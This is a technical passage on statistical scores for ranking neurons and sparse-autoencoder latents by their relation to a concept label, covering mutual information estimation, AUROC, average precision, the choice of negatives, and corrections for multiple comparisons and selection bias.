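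Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger point out in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004) that any smooth one-to-one change of a variable leaves its mutual information the same. We can therefore double a neuron's activations, reverse their sign or (if they are positive) take their logarithms without changing the mutual information. Taking logarithms does change the correlation. Ross adds in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (2014) that mutual information settles on a fixed value as the dataset grows.

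### A neuron that responds in two directions

Suppose a neuron outputs about +2 on half of the French texts, about −2 on the other half, and about 0 on texts in other languages, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around each value. The average output is 0 for both French and non-French texts, so the mean difference, $d$, the F-statistic and the correlation are all zero. The AUROC, which here is the chance that a random French text activates the neuron more than a random non-French one, is 0.5, the same as guessing, because half of the French texts score above nearly all the non-French texts and the rest score below them.

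The activation almost always predicts the label, because a value above +1 or below −1 nearly always comes from a French text. When the classes are the same size, the mutual information is over 0.99 bits, out of a maximum of 1.

Gated layers could contain neurons like this, since their activations can be positive or negative. In a GELU layer, the values would have to be higher, for example 0 or 4 on French texts and 2 on the rest. It is unclear how often either case occurs in practice.

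Even where such neurons exist, mutual information helps only if the +2 and the −2 fall in different rows of the activation matrix, since averaging over tokens would otherwise cancel them, and if the classifier that follows can use the neuron. A logistic probe with one weight cannot, because its predicted probability can only rise or only fall as the activation increases. This neuron would therefore top the ranking but add nothing to a 1-sparse probe.

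Splitting the neuron into a positive and a negative side, as described earlier, solves the second problem without mutual information. Each side then has a mean difference of 0.88 and a $d$ of 1.2, so the simple scores detect both, and a probe can use both columns.

### When it agrees with correlation

If a neuron's activations are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both classes, its mutual information with the class label depends only on $d$ and $p$, and it increases with $|d|$. Mutual information ranks such neurons in the same order as absolute correlation.

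For weak signals there is a simple formula. Mutual information also equals the entropy of the activation minus its average entropy within the classes. The entropy of a bell curve is the logarithm of its standard deviation plus a constant. When the classes overlap heavily, the distribution over all examples is itself close to a bell curve, with the total standard deviation $s_t$. The constants cancel, leaving

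$$I \approx \log\frac{s_t}{s_w} = -\tfrac12\log(1-r^2) \approx \frac{r^2}{2} \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{2}\ \text{nats}$$

Kraskov and colleagues give $-\tfrac12\log(1-r^2)$ as the exact value for two jointly normal variables. A yes-or-no label isn't normal, so the formula is only approximate here, and it gets less accurate as the signal gets stronger. With equal classes and a $d$ of 1, the last expression gives 0.125 nats, while the true value is 0.111. For neuron B, the expression gives 1.1 nats, which is more than the entropy of the label.

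So mutual information can change the ranking only through neurons whose distributions differ in spread or shape. The drawback of capturing these differences is that we have to estimate the distributions from a limited number of examples.

### Estimating it with bins

The oldest method divides the range of activations into bins and replaces probabilities with observed frequencies:

$$\hat I = \sum_{b,\,y} \hat P(b,y)\,\log\frac{\hat P(b,y)}{\hat P(b)\,\hat P(y)}$$

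The mutual information estimate depends on where we place the bin edges. If we split the two-sided neuron's range at 0, each bin holds half of each class and the estimate is zero. If we split it at −1 and +1 instead, the estimate is almost one bit, the maximum.

Using many bins avoids such accidents but biases the estimate upwards, because random unevenness between bins looks like information. For a neuron unrelated to the label, $2n\hat I$ (in nats) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (bins − 1)(classes − 1) degrees of freedom, and the average of that distribution is its degrees of freedom. The average estimate is therefore

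$$\frac{(\text{bins}-1)(\text{classes}-1)}{2n}\ \text{nats}$$

when it should be zero. With 10 bins, two classes and 200 texts, this is 0.0225 nats, about three times what neuron A really carries.

If every neuron has the same number of bins, the bias is about the same for all of them and barely changes their order. The random scatter around that bias affects the ranking more. Mutual information is more vulnerable to this scatter than correlation because it is sensitive to every kind of difference, so more kinds of coincidence can raise it. In a layer of 16,384 neurons with no relation to the concept, we would expect the highest of these binned estimates to be around 0.09 nats, as high as for a neuron that is truly related to the concept with a $d$ of almost 0.9. The highest absolute correlation would be around 0.28, which corresponds to a $d$ of 0.6.

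Subtracting the expected bias is a standard correction, but Paninski (2003) warns that in some data regimes even "corrected" estimates are likely to remain biased, and that the usual confidence intervals are far too narrow.

There is also no simple rule for the size of the bins. Ross drew datasets of 10,000 examples with three classes from distributions whose mutual information he could calculate exactly. Bins of about 100 examples worked best when the activations in each class followed block-shaped distributions, and bins of about 600 worked best when they followed bell curves. With one example per bin, the estimate equals the entropy of the label for any neuron, and with all the examples in one bin, it is zero.

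### Estimating it with nearest neighbours

Ross's alternative has no bins. It adapts a method that Kraskov and colleagues devised for two continuous variables, and it works from the distances between neighbouring activations. We first choose a small number of neighbours, $\kappa$ (usually written $k$, but $k$ here is the number of selected neurons). Then, for each example $i$:

1. Find the distance from its activation to the $\kappa$-th nearest activation among examples with the same label.
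2. Count all the other examples, of either label, that lie within this distance, including the $\kappa$-th neighbour itself. Call the count $c_i$.

With $n_{y_i}$ for the number of examples that share the label of example $i$ (itself included), the estimate is

$$\hat I = \psi(n) + \psi(\kappa) - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\psi(n_{y_i}) + \psi(c_i)\bigr]\ \text{nats}$$

The digamma function $\psi$ behaves like a logarithm corrected for small counts. It satisfies $\psi(1) \approx -0.577$ and $\psi(x+1) = \psi(x) + 1/x$.

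If the neuron separates the classes, an example's closest neighbours all share its label, so $c_i = \kappa$ and the two terms cancel. This leaves the average of $\psi(n) - \psi(n_{y_i})$ over the examples, which is close to the entropy of the label. If the neuron is irrelevant and half the examples are positive, we have to go through about $2\kappa$ neighbours to find $\kappa$ with the same label. These larger counts cancel the rest of the formula, so the estimate is near zero.

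Here is the calculation for eight texts, with $\kappa = 1$. The neuron is two-sided, but the activation for one non-French text falls among those for the French texts.

| Text | Activation | Distance to nearest with same label | Count $c_i$ | $\psi(c_i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −2.1 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.577 |
| French | −1.9 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.577 |
| French | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.423 |
| French | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.423 |
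| Other | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.577 |
| Other | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.577 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.577 |
| Other | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3 | 0.923 |

The last column averages −0.140. With $\psi(8) = 2.016$ and $\psi(4) = 1.256$, the estimate is 2.016 − 0.577 − 1.256 + 0.140 = 0.32 nats. The mean difference for the same eight texts is −0.43, mostly because of the stray text.

If the stray text had an activation of 0.4 instead, every count would be 1 and the estimate would be 2.016 − 1.256 = 0.76 nats. This is above the ceiling of 0.69, which can happen when there are so few examples.

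Increasing $\kappa$ makes the estimates less noisy but blurs fine detail in the distributions. Kraskov and colleagues recommend values from 2 to 4. They found that the random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times the data. In their tests on continuous variables, the average estimate for unrelated pairs was zero, without the upward bias of binning, but they had no proof that this always holds.

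*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) provides more recent evidence on $\kappa$. It uses Ross's estimator to pick a few test questions that predict a language model's score on a whole benchmark. For questions marked right or wrong, five neighbours worked best and results got markedly worse above seven. Selecting questions by mutual information mostly worked better than selecting them by F-statistic, except when too many neighbours made the mutual information estimates inaccurate.

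### Activations that tie at zero

The nearest-neighbour method assumes that no two activations are exactly equal, which is often false for neurons. ReLU neurons and sparse-autoencoder latents are exactly zero on many inputs, and Gurnee and colleagues describe an enormous spike around zero after GELU, which maps all strongly negative inputs to values near zero. Storing activations at low precision creates more ties. The 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, has only 128 values from 1 up to 2.

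Suppose there are 500 French texts and 500 others, and a latent is active on 200 of the French texts and zero on the rest of the 1,000. Its true mutual information is 0.16 nats. For each of the 800 texts at zero, the distance to the third-nearest neighbour is zero, but all 800 lie within that distance. Using 800 as the neighbour count in the formula gives an estimate of about −3.9 nats, which makes a useful latent look worthless.

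Kraskov and colleagues suggest breaking the ties by adding random noise on the order of 10⁻¹⁰. The noise spreads the 800 zeros over a narrow range in which French and other texts are mixed in proportion to their numbers, so the counts become meaningful and the estimate is about 0.16.

Python users will probably use scikit-learn's *mutual_info_classif*, which uses three neighbours by default. Its source code, *_mutual_info.py*, follows Ross's formula. It converts the activations to 64-bit numbers, divides each column by its standard deviation and then adds noise of about 10⁻¹⁰. The conversion is essential because adding 10⁻¹⁰ to an activation of 1 in 32-bit arithmetic changes nothing. Because the noise is random, neurons with nearly equal scores can swap places between runs unless the user fixes the random seed.

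The code also replaces negative estimates with zero. In the documentation's example, which has 100 samples and ten variables, all six variables that are pure noise score 0. In a real layer, thousands of neurons may share that score, so their order at the bottom of the list is arbitrary.

A more serious problem arises when we store latents as a sparse matrix, the natural format for data that is mostly zeros. By default, scikit-learn treats the columns of a sparse matrix as discrete, so each distinct activation becomes its own category. A category with one text in it predicts that text's label perfectly. Suppose a latent is active on 250 of the 500 French texts and 250 of the others, with a different value each time. It carries no information about whether a text is French, but it would score 0.35 nats, twice as much as the useful latent above. The ranking would largely reflect how often each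 latent is active. To avoid this, we have to convert the matrix to dense format first.

*Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) gives an estimator that handles ties without adding noise, so it returns the same answer every time. Where the distance to the $\kappa$-th neighbour is zero, the estimator replaces $\kappa$ with the number of examples that share both the activation and the label. For the French latent, each French text at zero then has about 300 neighbours of its own class among 800 in total, which is the right proportion. Gao and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true value under mild conditions, and in their experiments the method did better than adding noise or binning.

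### AUROC

We can compute the AUROC without estimating a distribution. We compare every positive example with every negative one and find the share of pairs in which the positive has the higher activation, counting ties as half. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 on three French texts and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on three non-French texts. The first French text has a higher activation than all three non-French texts, and the second and third each have a higher activation than two of them. The AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

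AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of positives found against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the cut-off moves. The number of positive–negative pairs in which the positive example scores higher is the Mann–Whitney $U$ statistic, so the AUROC is $U/(n_1 n_0)$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the two classes.

For bell curves with equal spread, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.57 for neuron A and 0.98 for neuron B, so the AUROC again ranks them in the same order as the correlation.

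The AUROC differs from the correlation mainly in how it treats extreme values. The neuron that outputs 200 on one harmful request and 0 on everything else has an AUROC of only 0.505. The single activation of 30 that cut neuron B's $d$ from 3 to 0.38 leaves its AUROC at 0.98, because the AUROC depends on the text ranking above all the negatives, not on how far above them it is.

An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, since it belongs to a neuron whose activation reliably drops when the concept is present. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore use

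$$\text{selectivity} = 2\,\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

with $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the numbers of images of two butterfly subspecies. An AUROC of 0.2 and one of 0.8 both give 0.6. They reduce each latent of a vision model to its highest activation anywhere in an image and rank the latents by this score. For several pairs of subspecies that mimic each other, latents for the markings that experts use to tell them apart came out near the top. The two-sided neuron still scores zero, because taking the absolute value allows for either direction but not for both at once.

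### Average precision and expert units

Average precision gives the most weight to the top of the order. We sort the examples from highest activation to lowest. At each positive example we record the precision, which is the share of positives among the examples up to and including that one, and then we average these values. In the six texts above, the French ones are in positions 1, 3 and 4, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and their average is 0.81. A random order gives an average precision of roughly the share of positives in the data.

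Suau and colleagues brought this score to language models in 2020. They treated each unit as a detector for a concept, ranked the units by average precision, and called the best ones expert units. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, apply the method to the Big Five personality traits. Their examples are the 60 statements of a standard personality questionnaire, twelve for each trait. They record each feed-forward unit's value at the last token, before the nonlinearity, and keep the 1,000 units with the highest average precision for each trait. In Llama 3 8B these units cluster around layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19.

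Sixty statements are a small sample for ranking the 458,752 units in Llama 3 8B. With twelve positives and 48 negatives, about 1,000 units would reach an AUROC of 0.77 or more even if none had any connection to a trait. Some of the units were probably selected by chance, although their clustering in particular layers suggests that many were not.

Harada and Hamada also find that the top tenth of units for one trait overlaps far less with the top tenth for another than chance would predict. They take this as a sign that many units are tied to a single trait, but some of the low overlap comes from how the score works. If the twelve extraversion statements are at the top of a unit's list, the twelve agreeableness statements can't be there too.

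Average precision is one-sided, like a signed mean difference. With equal classes, a neuron whose activations are higher on every negative than on any positive has an average precision of 0.31, below the 0.5 of a random order, even though it separates the classes perfectly. To find such neurons, we also have to score the negated activations.

### Which differences each score detects

Four made-up neurons show how the scores respond to different patterns. The classes are equal in size. Activations on negative examples follow a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the two-sided neuron and 1 for the others.

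| Activations on positive examples | Mean difference | Correlation | AUROC | Average precision | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same curve, shifted up by 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Near +2 or −2 (the two-sided neuron) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Same average, three times the spread | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 10 on a tenth of them, otherwise as on negatives | 1 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

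The third neuron has more mutual information with the label than the first. We get 74% of examples right if we label them positive when the third neuron's activation is above 1.57 or below −1.57, compared with 69% for the best cut-off on the first neuron. But a score that only measures whether activations are consistently higher or lower for positive examples doesn't detect the third neuron's relationship to the label.

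Average precision detects the second and third neurons, which the AUROC misses, because positive examples fill the top of both rankings. This depends on which class is spread out. If the negatives were near +2 or −2 and the positives near 0, the average precision would fall to 0.45, while the mutual information would stay the same.

The fourth neuron has the same mean difference as the first but scores lower on everything else because it doesn't respond to 90% of the positives. Someone looking for a neuron that fires strongly only on positives might still prefer it. None of these scores ranks it first, and precision among the most active examples is a better measure for that purpose.

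There is little evidence on how much the choice matters for real neurons. In a comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, mutual information took about a hundred times as long as the mean difference and led to probes of almost the same accuracy. However, they first filtered neurons by mean difference, which would usually have removed neurons like the second and third in the table, and a linear probe could have made little use of any that remained.

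## How the labelled data shapes the ranking

Every score described so far depends on the labelled examples as much as on the neuron. Poorly matched negatives, a rare concept or a small sample can rank the wrong neuron first, even when we calculate the score correctly.

### Choosing the negatives

Suppose we want to find neurons that respond to politicians, an example from Gurnee and colleagues. If the dataset contains only names of people, some of whom are politicians, a neuron for politics in general can score as well as a neuron for politicians, because none of the negatives is political. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron for people in general also scores well, because few random tokens refer to people.

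Here are the average activations of three made-up neurons on four kinds of text:

| Neuron responds to | Politicians' names | Other people's names | Other political text | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Politics | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The politician, people and politics neurons have mean differences of 3, 4 and 4 when the negatives are random tokens, so the politician neuron ranks last. If the negatives are other people's names, the scores are 3, 0 and 4, and the politics neuron ranks first. If the negatives are other political text, the scores are 3, 4 and 0, and the people neuron ranks first. The politician neuron ranks first only if the negatives include enough of both. For example, the scores are 3, 2 and 2 when half the negatives are names and half are political text.

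Adding a few of these hard negatives to a large random sample still leaves the politician neuron below the two broader neurons when ranked by mean difference. If 5% of the negatives are other people's names, 5% are political text and the rest are random tokens, the politician neuron scores 3 and the other two score 3.8. The standardised difference ranks the politician neuron first because the hard negatives also increase the scatter of the two broader neurons. If every neuron has a standard deviation of 0.5 on each kind of text and the classes are equal in size, the standardised scores are 6.0 for the politician neuron and 4.8 for the other two.

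Hard negatives rule out only the confusions that a researcher has thought of. Gurnee and colleagues studied 21 compound words, such as "social security", and used as negatives phrases that share just one of the two words. Many neurons separated the classes almost perfectly, but on a much larger body of text the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For one neuron that responds to "prime factors", 16 of the 20 strongest activations in ten billion tokens were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A broad sample of ordinary text is therefore also useful, because it can reveal unexpected responses.

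Labels can also coincide with an unintended property. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire on the names of athletes in a particular sport. When they averaged the activations for each token in the vocabulary, most of these neurons responded to anything about the sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

Some datasets have well-matched negatives. In the parliamentary proceedings, all nine languages share the same setting and style, so a neuron that responds to formal debate can't be mistaken for a French neuron. Harada and Hamada use the statements about the other four personality traits as negatives, which similarly removes units that respond to any statement about personality. But a unit that responds to a word that happens to be common in the twelve extraversion statements could still rank high.

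### When the positives share a vocabulary

Several studies have compared written-out reasoning with other text to find sparse-autoencoder latents that represent reasoning. Reasoning texts also share words such as "wait" and "let", so a latent that detects only "wait" can score highly on such data. If it outputs 1 when the word is present and 0 otherwise, and the word occurs in 60% of the reasoning texts and 5% of the others, its mean difference is 0.55 and its $d$ is 1.45. If the word were equally common in both classes, both scores would be zero.

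Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this happens. Their positives were 1,000 texts from a collection of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or, in separate runs, 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning on many subjects. Their negatives were 1,000 samples of general web text. The researchers used at most 64 tokens at a time, kept each latent's highest activation, and ranked the latents by $d$. The average $d$ of the top 100 latents was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the 14 main configurations across three models.

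They then inserted a few tokens, usually three, into ordinary web text. For each latent, they chose tokens that had strongly activated it in the reasoning texts. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and kept the largest effect. In the main configurations, 45% to 90% of the top 100 latents responded, meaning their activation rose significantly, with a $d$ of at least 0.2. In two Gemma 2 models, the share was 43% to 56%.

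Chance can explain very few of the positive results, even though taking the best of eight attempts favours them. With 500 texts in each condition, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so a latent that didn't respond to the tokens would rarely reach 0.2 even in eight attempts. A $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, but at a stricter threshold of 0.8, the share in the main configurations is still between 23% and 66%.

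Changing the score didn't help. In one configuration, 90% of the latents ranked by $d$ responded to inserted tokens, as did 95% of those ranked by AUROC and 96% of those ranked by frequency ratio, which compares how often a latent is active on reasoning texts and on other texts. All three scores measure how well a latent separates the same two sets of texts, and vocabulary alone separates them well.

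For latents that didn't respond to inserted tokens, Ma and colleagues had another language model write two kinds of counterexamples, texts without reasoning that activated the latent strongly and paraphrases of reasoning that barely activated it. One latent fired on instructions for ironing the collars of a shirt separately, apparently because it detects language about handling things one at a time. None of the 248 latents examined in the main configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning latent.

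This second test is very demanding. The other model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, and a latent for just one type of reasoning would probably fail. Ma and colleagues also accept that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents. The insertion results are more informative about the ranking itself. Even in the configuration with the fewest responsive latents, inserting tokens raised the average activation of the top 100 latents from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on real reasoning texts. However, latents with large activations dominate these averages.

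The ranking also depends on the choice of positives. For the same Gemma 3 model and layer, the top-100 lists from the two reasoning datasets shared only 11 to 32 latents. Two random lists would share fewer than one on average, so the lists are related, but most of each is specific to its dataset. Keeping only the shared latents would not have isolated reasoning, because the ones that Ma and colleagues examined with counterexamples turned out to detect things like mathematical notation and formal phrasing.

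### Rare concepts

Concepts that occur in only a small share of the inputs cause a different problem. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways of scoring how well a concept describes a neuron. They paired each neuron with its correct or best-fitting concept and then damaged the labels. In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the positive labels. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding them to random other inputs. A reliable score should be lower for the damaged labels, so they recorded the share of neurons for which it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

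They also ran a test on neurons whose function they knew, mostly in the final layer of classifiers. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and used the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) to measure how consistently the correct pairings ranked highest. AUPRC is 1 for a perfect ranking and near 0 for guessing.

| Score | Missing labels detected | Extra labels detected | Known functions (AUPRC) |
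|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Mean difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| AUROC, activation predicts label | 52.8% | 99.99% | 0.76 |
| AUROC, label predicts activation | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Average precision, activation predicts label | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.69 |

The two AUROC rows are easy to confuse. Oikarinen and colleagues use "AUC" for how well the label predicts whether the neuron is highly active. They use "inverse AUC" for the AUROC that we rank neurons by, which measures how well the activation predicts the label. Inverse AUC has the same weakness as the mean difference.

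Missing labels can lower a neuron's correlation much more than its mean difference. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on the 1% of inputs that contain the concept and 0 on all the others. If we delete half the positive labels, the remaining positives still average 1. The inputs that lost their labels now count as negatives, but they make up only about 0.5% of the negatives, so the negative average rises from 0 to 0.005 and the mean difference falls from 1 to 0.995. The correlation is the mean difference times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}/s_t$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs labelled positive and $s_t$ is the neuron's total standard deviation. Halving $p$ reduces the square root by about 30% and leaves $s_t$ unchanged, so the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71.

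For a concept that originally occurs in a share $\gamma$ of inputs, the values after the deletion are

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{2-\gamma}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}}$$

| Share of inputs with the concept | Mean difference | AUROC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 0.9995 | 0.9997 | 0.71 |

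Examples wrongly labelled as negative noticeably change all three scores when the concept is common. When it is rare, they hardly change the mean difference or the AUROC, because they make up a tiny fraction of the negatives.

These tests compare different labels for a single neuron, whereas a ranking compares neurons using the same labels. The factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives correlation its advantage in the missing-labels test, is therefore the same for every neuron and can't affect the order.

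Correlation can still rank neurons better than mean difference, but for a different reason. Suppose a concept occurs in 0.5% of tokens. Neuron E outputs 1 on exactly those tokens, and neuron F outputs 1 on them and on an equal number of unrelated tokens. The mean differences are 1 for E and 0.995 for F, so F would rank first by mean difference if its activations were 1% larger. The correlations are 1 for E and 0.71 for F, because the unrelated activations increase F's standard deviation by about 40%.

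The known-function test is closer to a ranking, since it compares neurons as well as concepts. But it pools scores from different concepts, which ranking neurons for one concept doesn't require. This may partly explain the poor result for average precision, which depends on how common the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that final-layer neurons could differ systematically from those in hidden layers.

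Correlation has this advantage only if the dataset keeps the concept rare. Many researchers use equal numbers of positives and negatives instead. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of research papers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was over 0.95 when titles were tested against random tokens. Yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section headings.

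Suppose one token in 1,000 belongs to a title and two in 1,000 belong to a section heading, and a neuron outputs 1 on both and 0 elsewhere. In ordinary text, its correlation with the title label is 0.58. In a balanced sample of 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random non-title tokens, we would expect only two of the negatives to activate it, which gives a correlation of 0.998. Giving the negatives more weight would restore the natural proportions, but the result would then depend on about two heading tokens, and 13% of such samples would contain none. A sample of 100,000 negatives would contain about 200 heading tokens.

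Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation detected extra labels only 60% of the time when they drew half of the inputs from those that activated the neuron most.

A score that is insensitive to missing labels can be useful when the labels are incomplete. Random negatives may include unlabelled examples of the concept, which lower a good neuron's correlation much more than its mean difference. The same happens when a generative model writes the positives and every other text counts as a negative. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the insensitivity desirable in that case, but advise against relying on such a score alone.

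### The best of half a million neurons

Even with perfect labels, some neurons score well by chance. If a neuron has no relation to the label, its correlation over $n$ examples varies around zero with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$. For 1,000 examples this is 0.032, and a single neuron will rarely be more than two or three standard errors from zero. But among the 524,288 neurons of Pythia 6.9B, we expect the most extreme to be about five standard errors away, a correlation of 0.15 to 0.16.

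| Labelled examples | Highest absolute correlation expected by chance | Equivalent $d$ with equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

These figures treat the neurons as independent, but real neurons are partly redundant, so the true values are usually somewhat lower. Collecting more examples helps much more than searching fewer neurons. Even in a single layer of 16,384 neurons, the most extreme one would still be about four standard errors from zero.

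Brain researchers face the same problem because a scan measures thousands of locations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict social emotions.

Chance also inflates the top scores when the signal is real. Suppose 1,000 neurons all have a true correlation of 0.10 with the label. With 1,000 examples, the top-ranked neuron will have a measured correlation of about 0.20, but it will average 0.10 on new data.

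Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, measured this inflation for the attention heads of Mistral-7B. Each head's score was the rank correlation between how differently it represents demographic groups and how differently those groups answered real surveys. For groups defined by race and religion, the best of 1,024 heads scored 0.45, but correcting for selection lowered this to between 0.21 and 0.32. For groups defined by age and party, the score fell less, from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63. For race and religion, the top-scoring head also changed depending on which half of the groups Robbani used to choose it.

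### Permutation baselines

A permutation baseline estimates how high the best score would be if the labels were unrelated to the neurons' activations. We shuffle the labels among the texts, score every neuron again and record only the highest score. After repeating this 999 times, we compare the real highest score with the 999 shuffled ones. If three of the shuffled scores are at least as high, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.004. In Robbani's study, the 95th percentile of the shuffled maximum was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group, so a head could reach 0.4 without any real relationship.

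Shuffling the labels keeps each text's activations together, so it preserves the relationships between neurons. It also works when the $1/\sqrt n$ rule fails. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 texts are positive and a latent is active on a single text. That text has a 1% chance of being positive, and if it is, the correlation is 0.31, or ten standard errors by the usual rule. Among thousands of such latents, many would rank highly by chance. If several examples come from the same document and share a label, we should shuffle whole documents, because otherwise the baseline will be too low.

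Shuffling the labels tests whether a neuron's score exceeds chance, which comparing neurons with each other can't do. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, ranked 2,304 neurons of a model for tabular data by their mutual information with medical diagnosis codes. They turned each neuron's rank into one of two p-values, so the top neuron always got 1/2,304, whether or not it had a real connection to the diagnosis. After correction for all the neuron–concept pairs, a p-value of that size can't be significant. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that significance effectively depended on their other measure, of how specific a neuron is to one concept. The best pair was significant in two of four tasks. In one of the other two, the chosen neuron ranked first for mutual information with its diagnosis code, but its corrected p-value was 1.00.

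### Controlling the false discovery rate

The permutation test of the highest score limits the chance of even one false positive. The Bonferroni correction does the same by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 524,288 neurons and an overall threshold of 0.05, each neuron needs a p-value below about $10^{-7}$, which requires a correlation of about 0.17 with 1,000 examples.

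If we want a long list of neurons and can accept a few mistakes, we can control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false entries on the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $N$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{N}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share. It then keeps that neuron and all those before it. For five neurons with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.6, and $q$ = 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first four neurons pass. Bonferroni would apply the limit of 0.01 to all five and keep only the first.

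In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) applied this procedure to sparse autoencoders with 12,288 latents each, trained on a model that designs proteins. They scored each latent by how well it separated hazardous proteins from harmless ones, using AUROC and the matching Mann–Whitney test. At a false discovery rate of 5%, about 70 latents passed in an early block of the model and about 340 in a later one. The best latent in the later block had an AUROC of 0.819. We would expect at most about 17 of the 340 to be false discoveries.

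Studies that test many concepts also need to correct for the number of concepts. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compares the steering effect of selected neurons with that of random sets for 72 labels. The difference was significant for 43 labels before correction and 42 after the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

None of these corrections can detect a confounded label. All the reasoning latents that Ma and colleagues tested had already passed a Bonferroni-corrected test at 0.01. A latent for "wait" does separate the two sets of texts, so more data only makes its p-value smaller. One way to look for confounding is to score the suspected confounder. Yu and Olson matched the harmless proteins to the hazardous ones by length, then confirmed that length alone gave an AUROC below 0.55.

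### Scoring on held-out data

The simplest correction for inflated scores is to rank the neurons on one part of the data and score the top $k$ again on the rest. A neuron that reached 0.15 by chance will then have an expected correlation of zero. We also need to correct for only $k$ tests, since we retest only those neurons. However, splitting the data leaves fewer examples for the ranking, which makes its order noisier.

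We have to select the neurons without using the held-out examples. Suppose we give 100 texts random labels, use all of them to choose the ten best of 524,288 unrelated neurons, and only then cross-validate a probe on those ten. The probe would appear to be about 90% accurate, although its true accuracy is 50%. Repeating the ranking within each training fold avoids this error.

The two parts must also not share closely related examples. Proteins from the same family resemble each other, so a random split puts close relatives on both sides. Yu and Olson's probe on the raw activations of an early block had an AUROC of 0.72 with a random split, but only 0.59 when they kept similar proteins on the same side. Passages from the same document or author can cause the same problem in text, so splitting by document or author is safer than splitting by sentence.

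## Redundant neurons in the top k

A univariate filter gives two neurons with identical activations the same score. If one of them is in the top $k$, the other usually is too, although it adds no information. *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* (2025) describes this as a drawback of ranking by relevance alone. The $k$ highest-scoring neurons may therefore predict the concept less accurately than some other set of $k$ neurons.

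### What a second neuron adds

Let $A$ and $B$ now stand for the activations of any two neurons. The chain rule for mutual information splits what they jointly reveal about the label $Y$ into two parts:

$$I(Y;A,B) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;B\,|\,A)$$

The information that neurons $A$ and $B$ together give about $Y$ is $I(Y;A) + I(Y;B \mid A)$. The first term is $A$'s own score. The second is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once we know $A$. A filter instead ranks $B$ by $I(Y;B)$, which takes no account of $A$.

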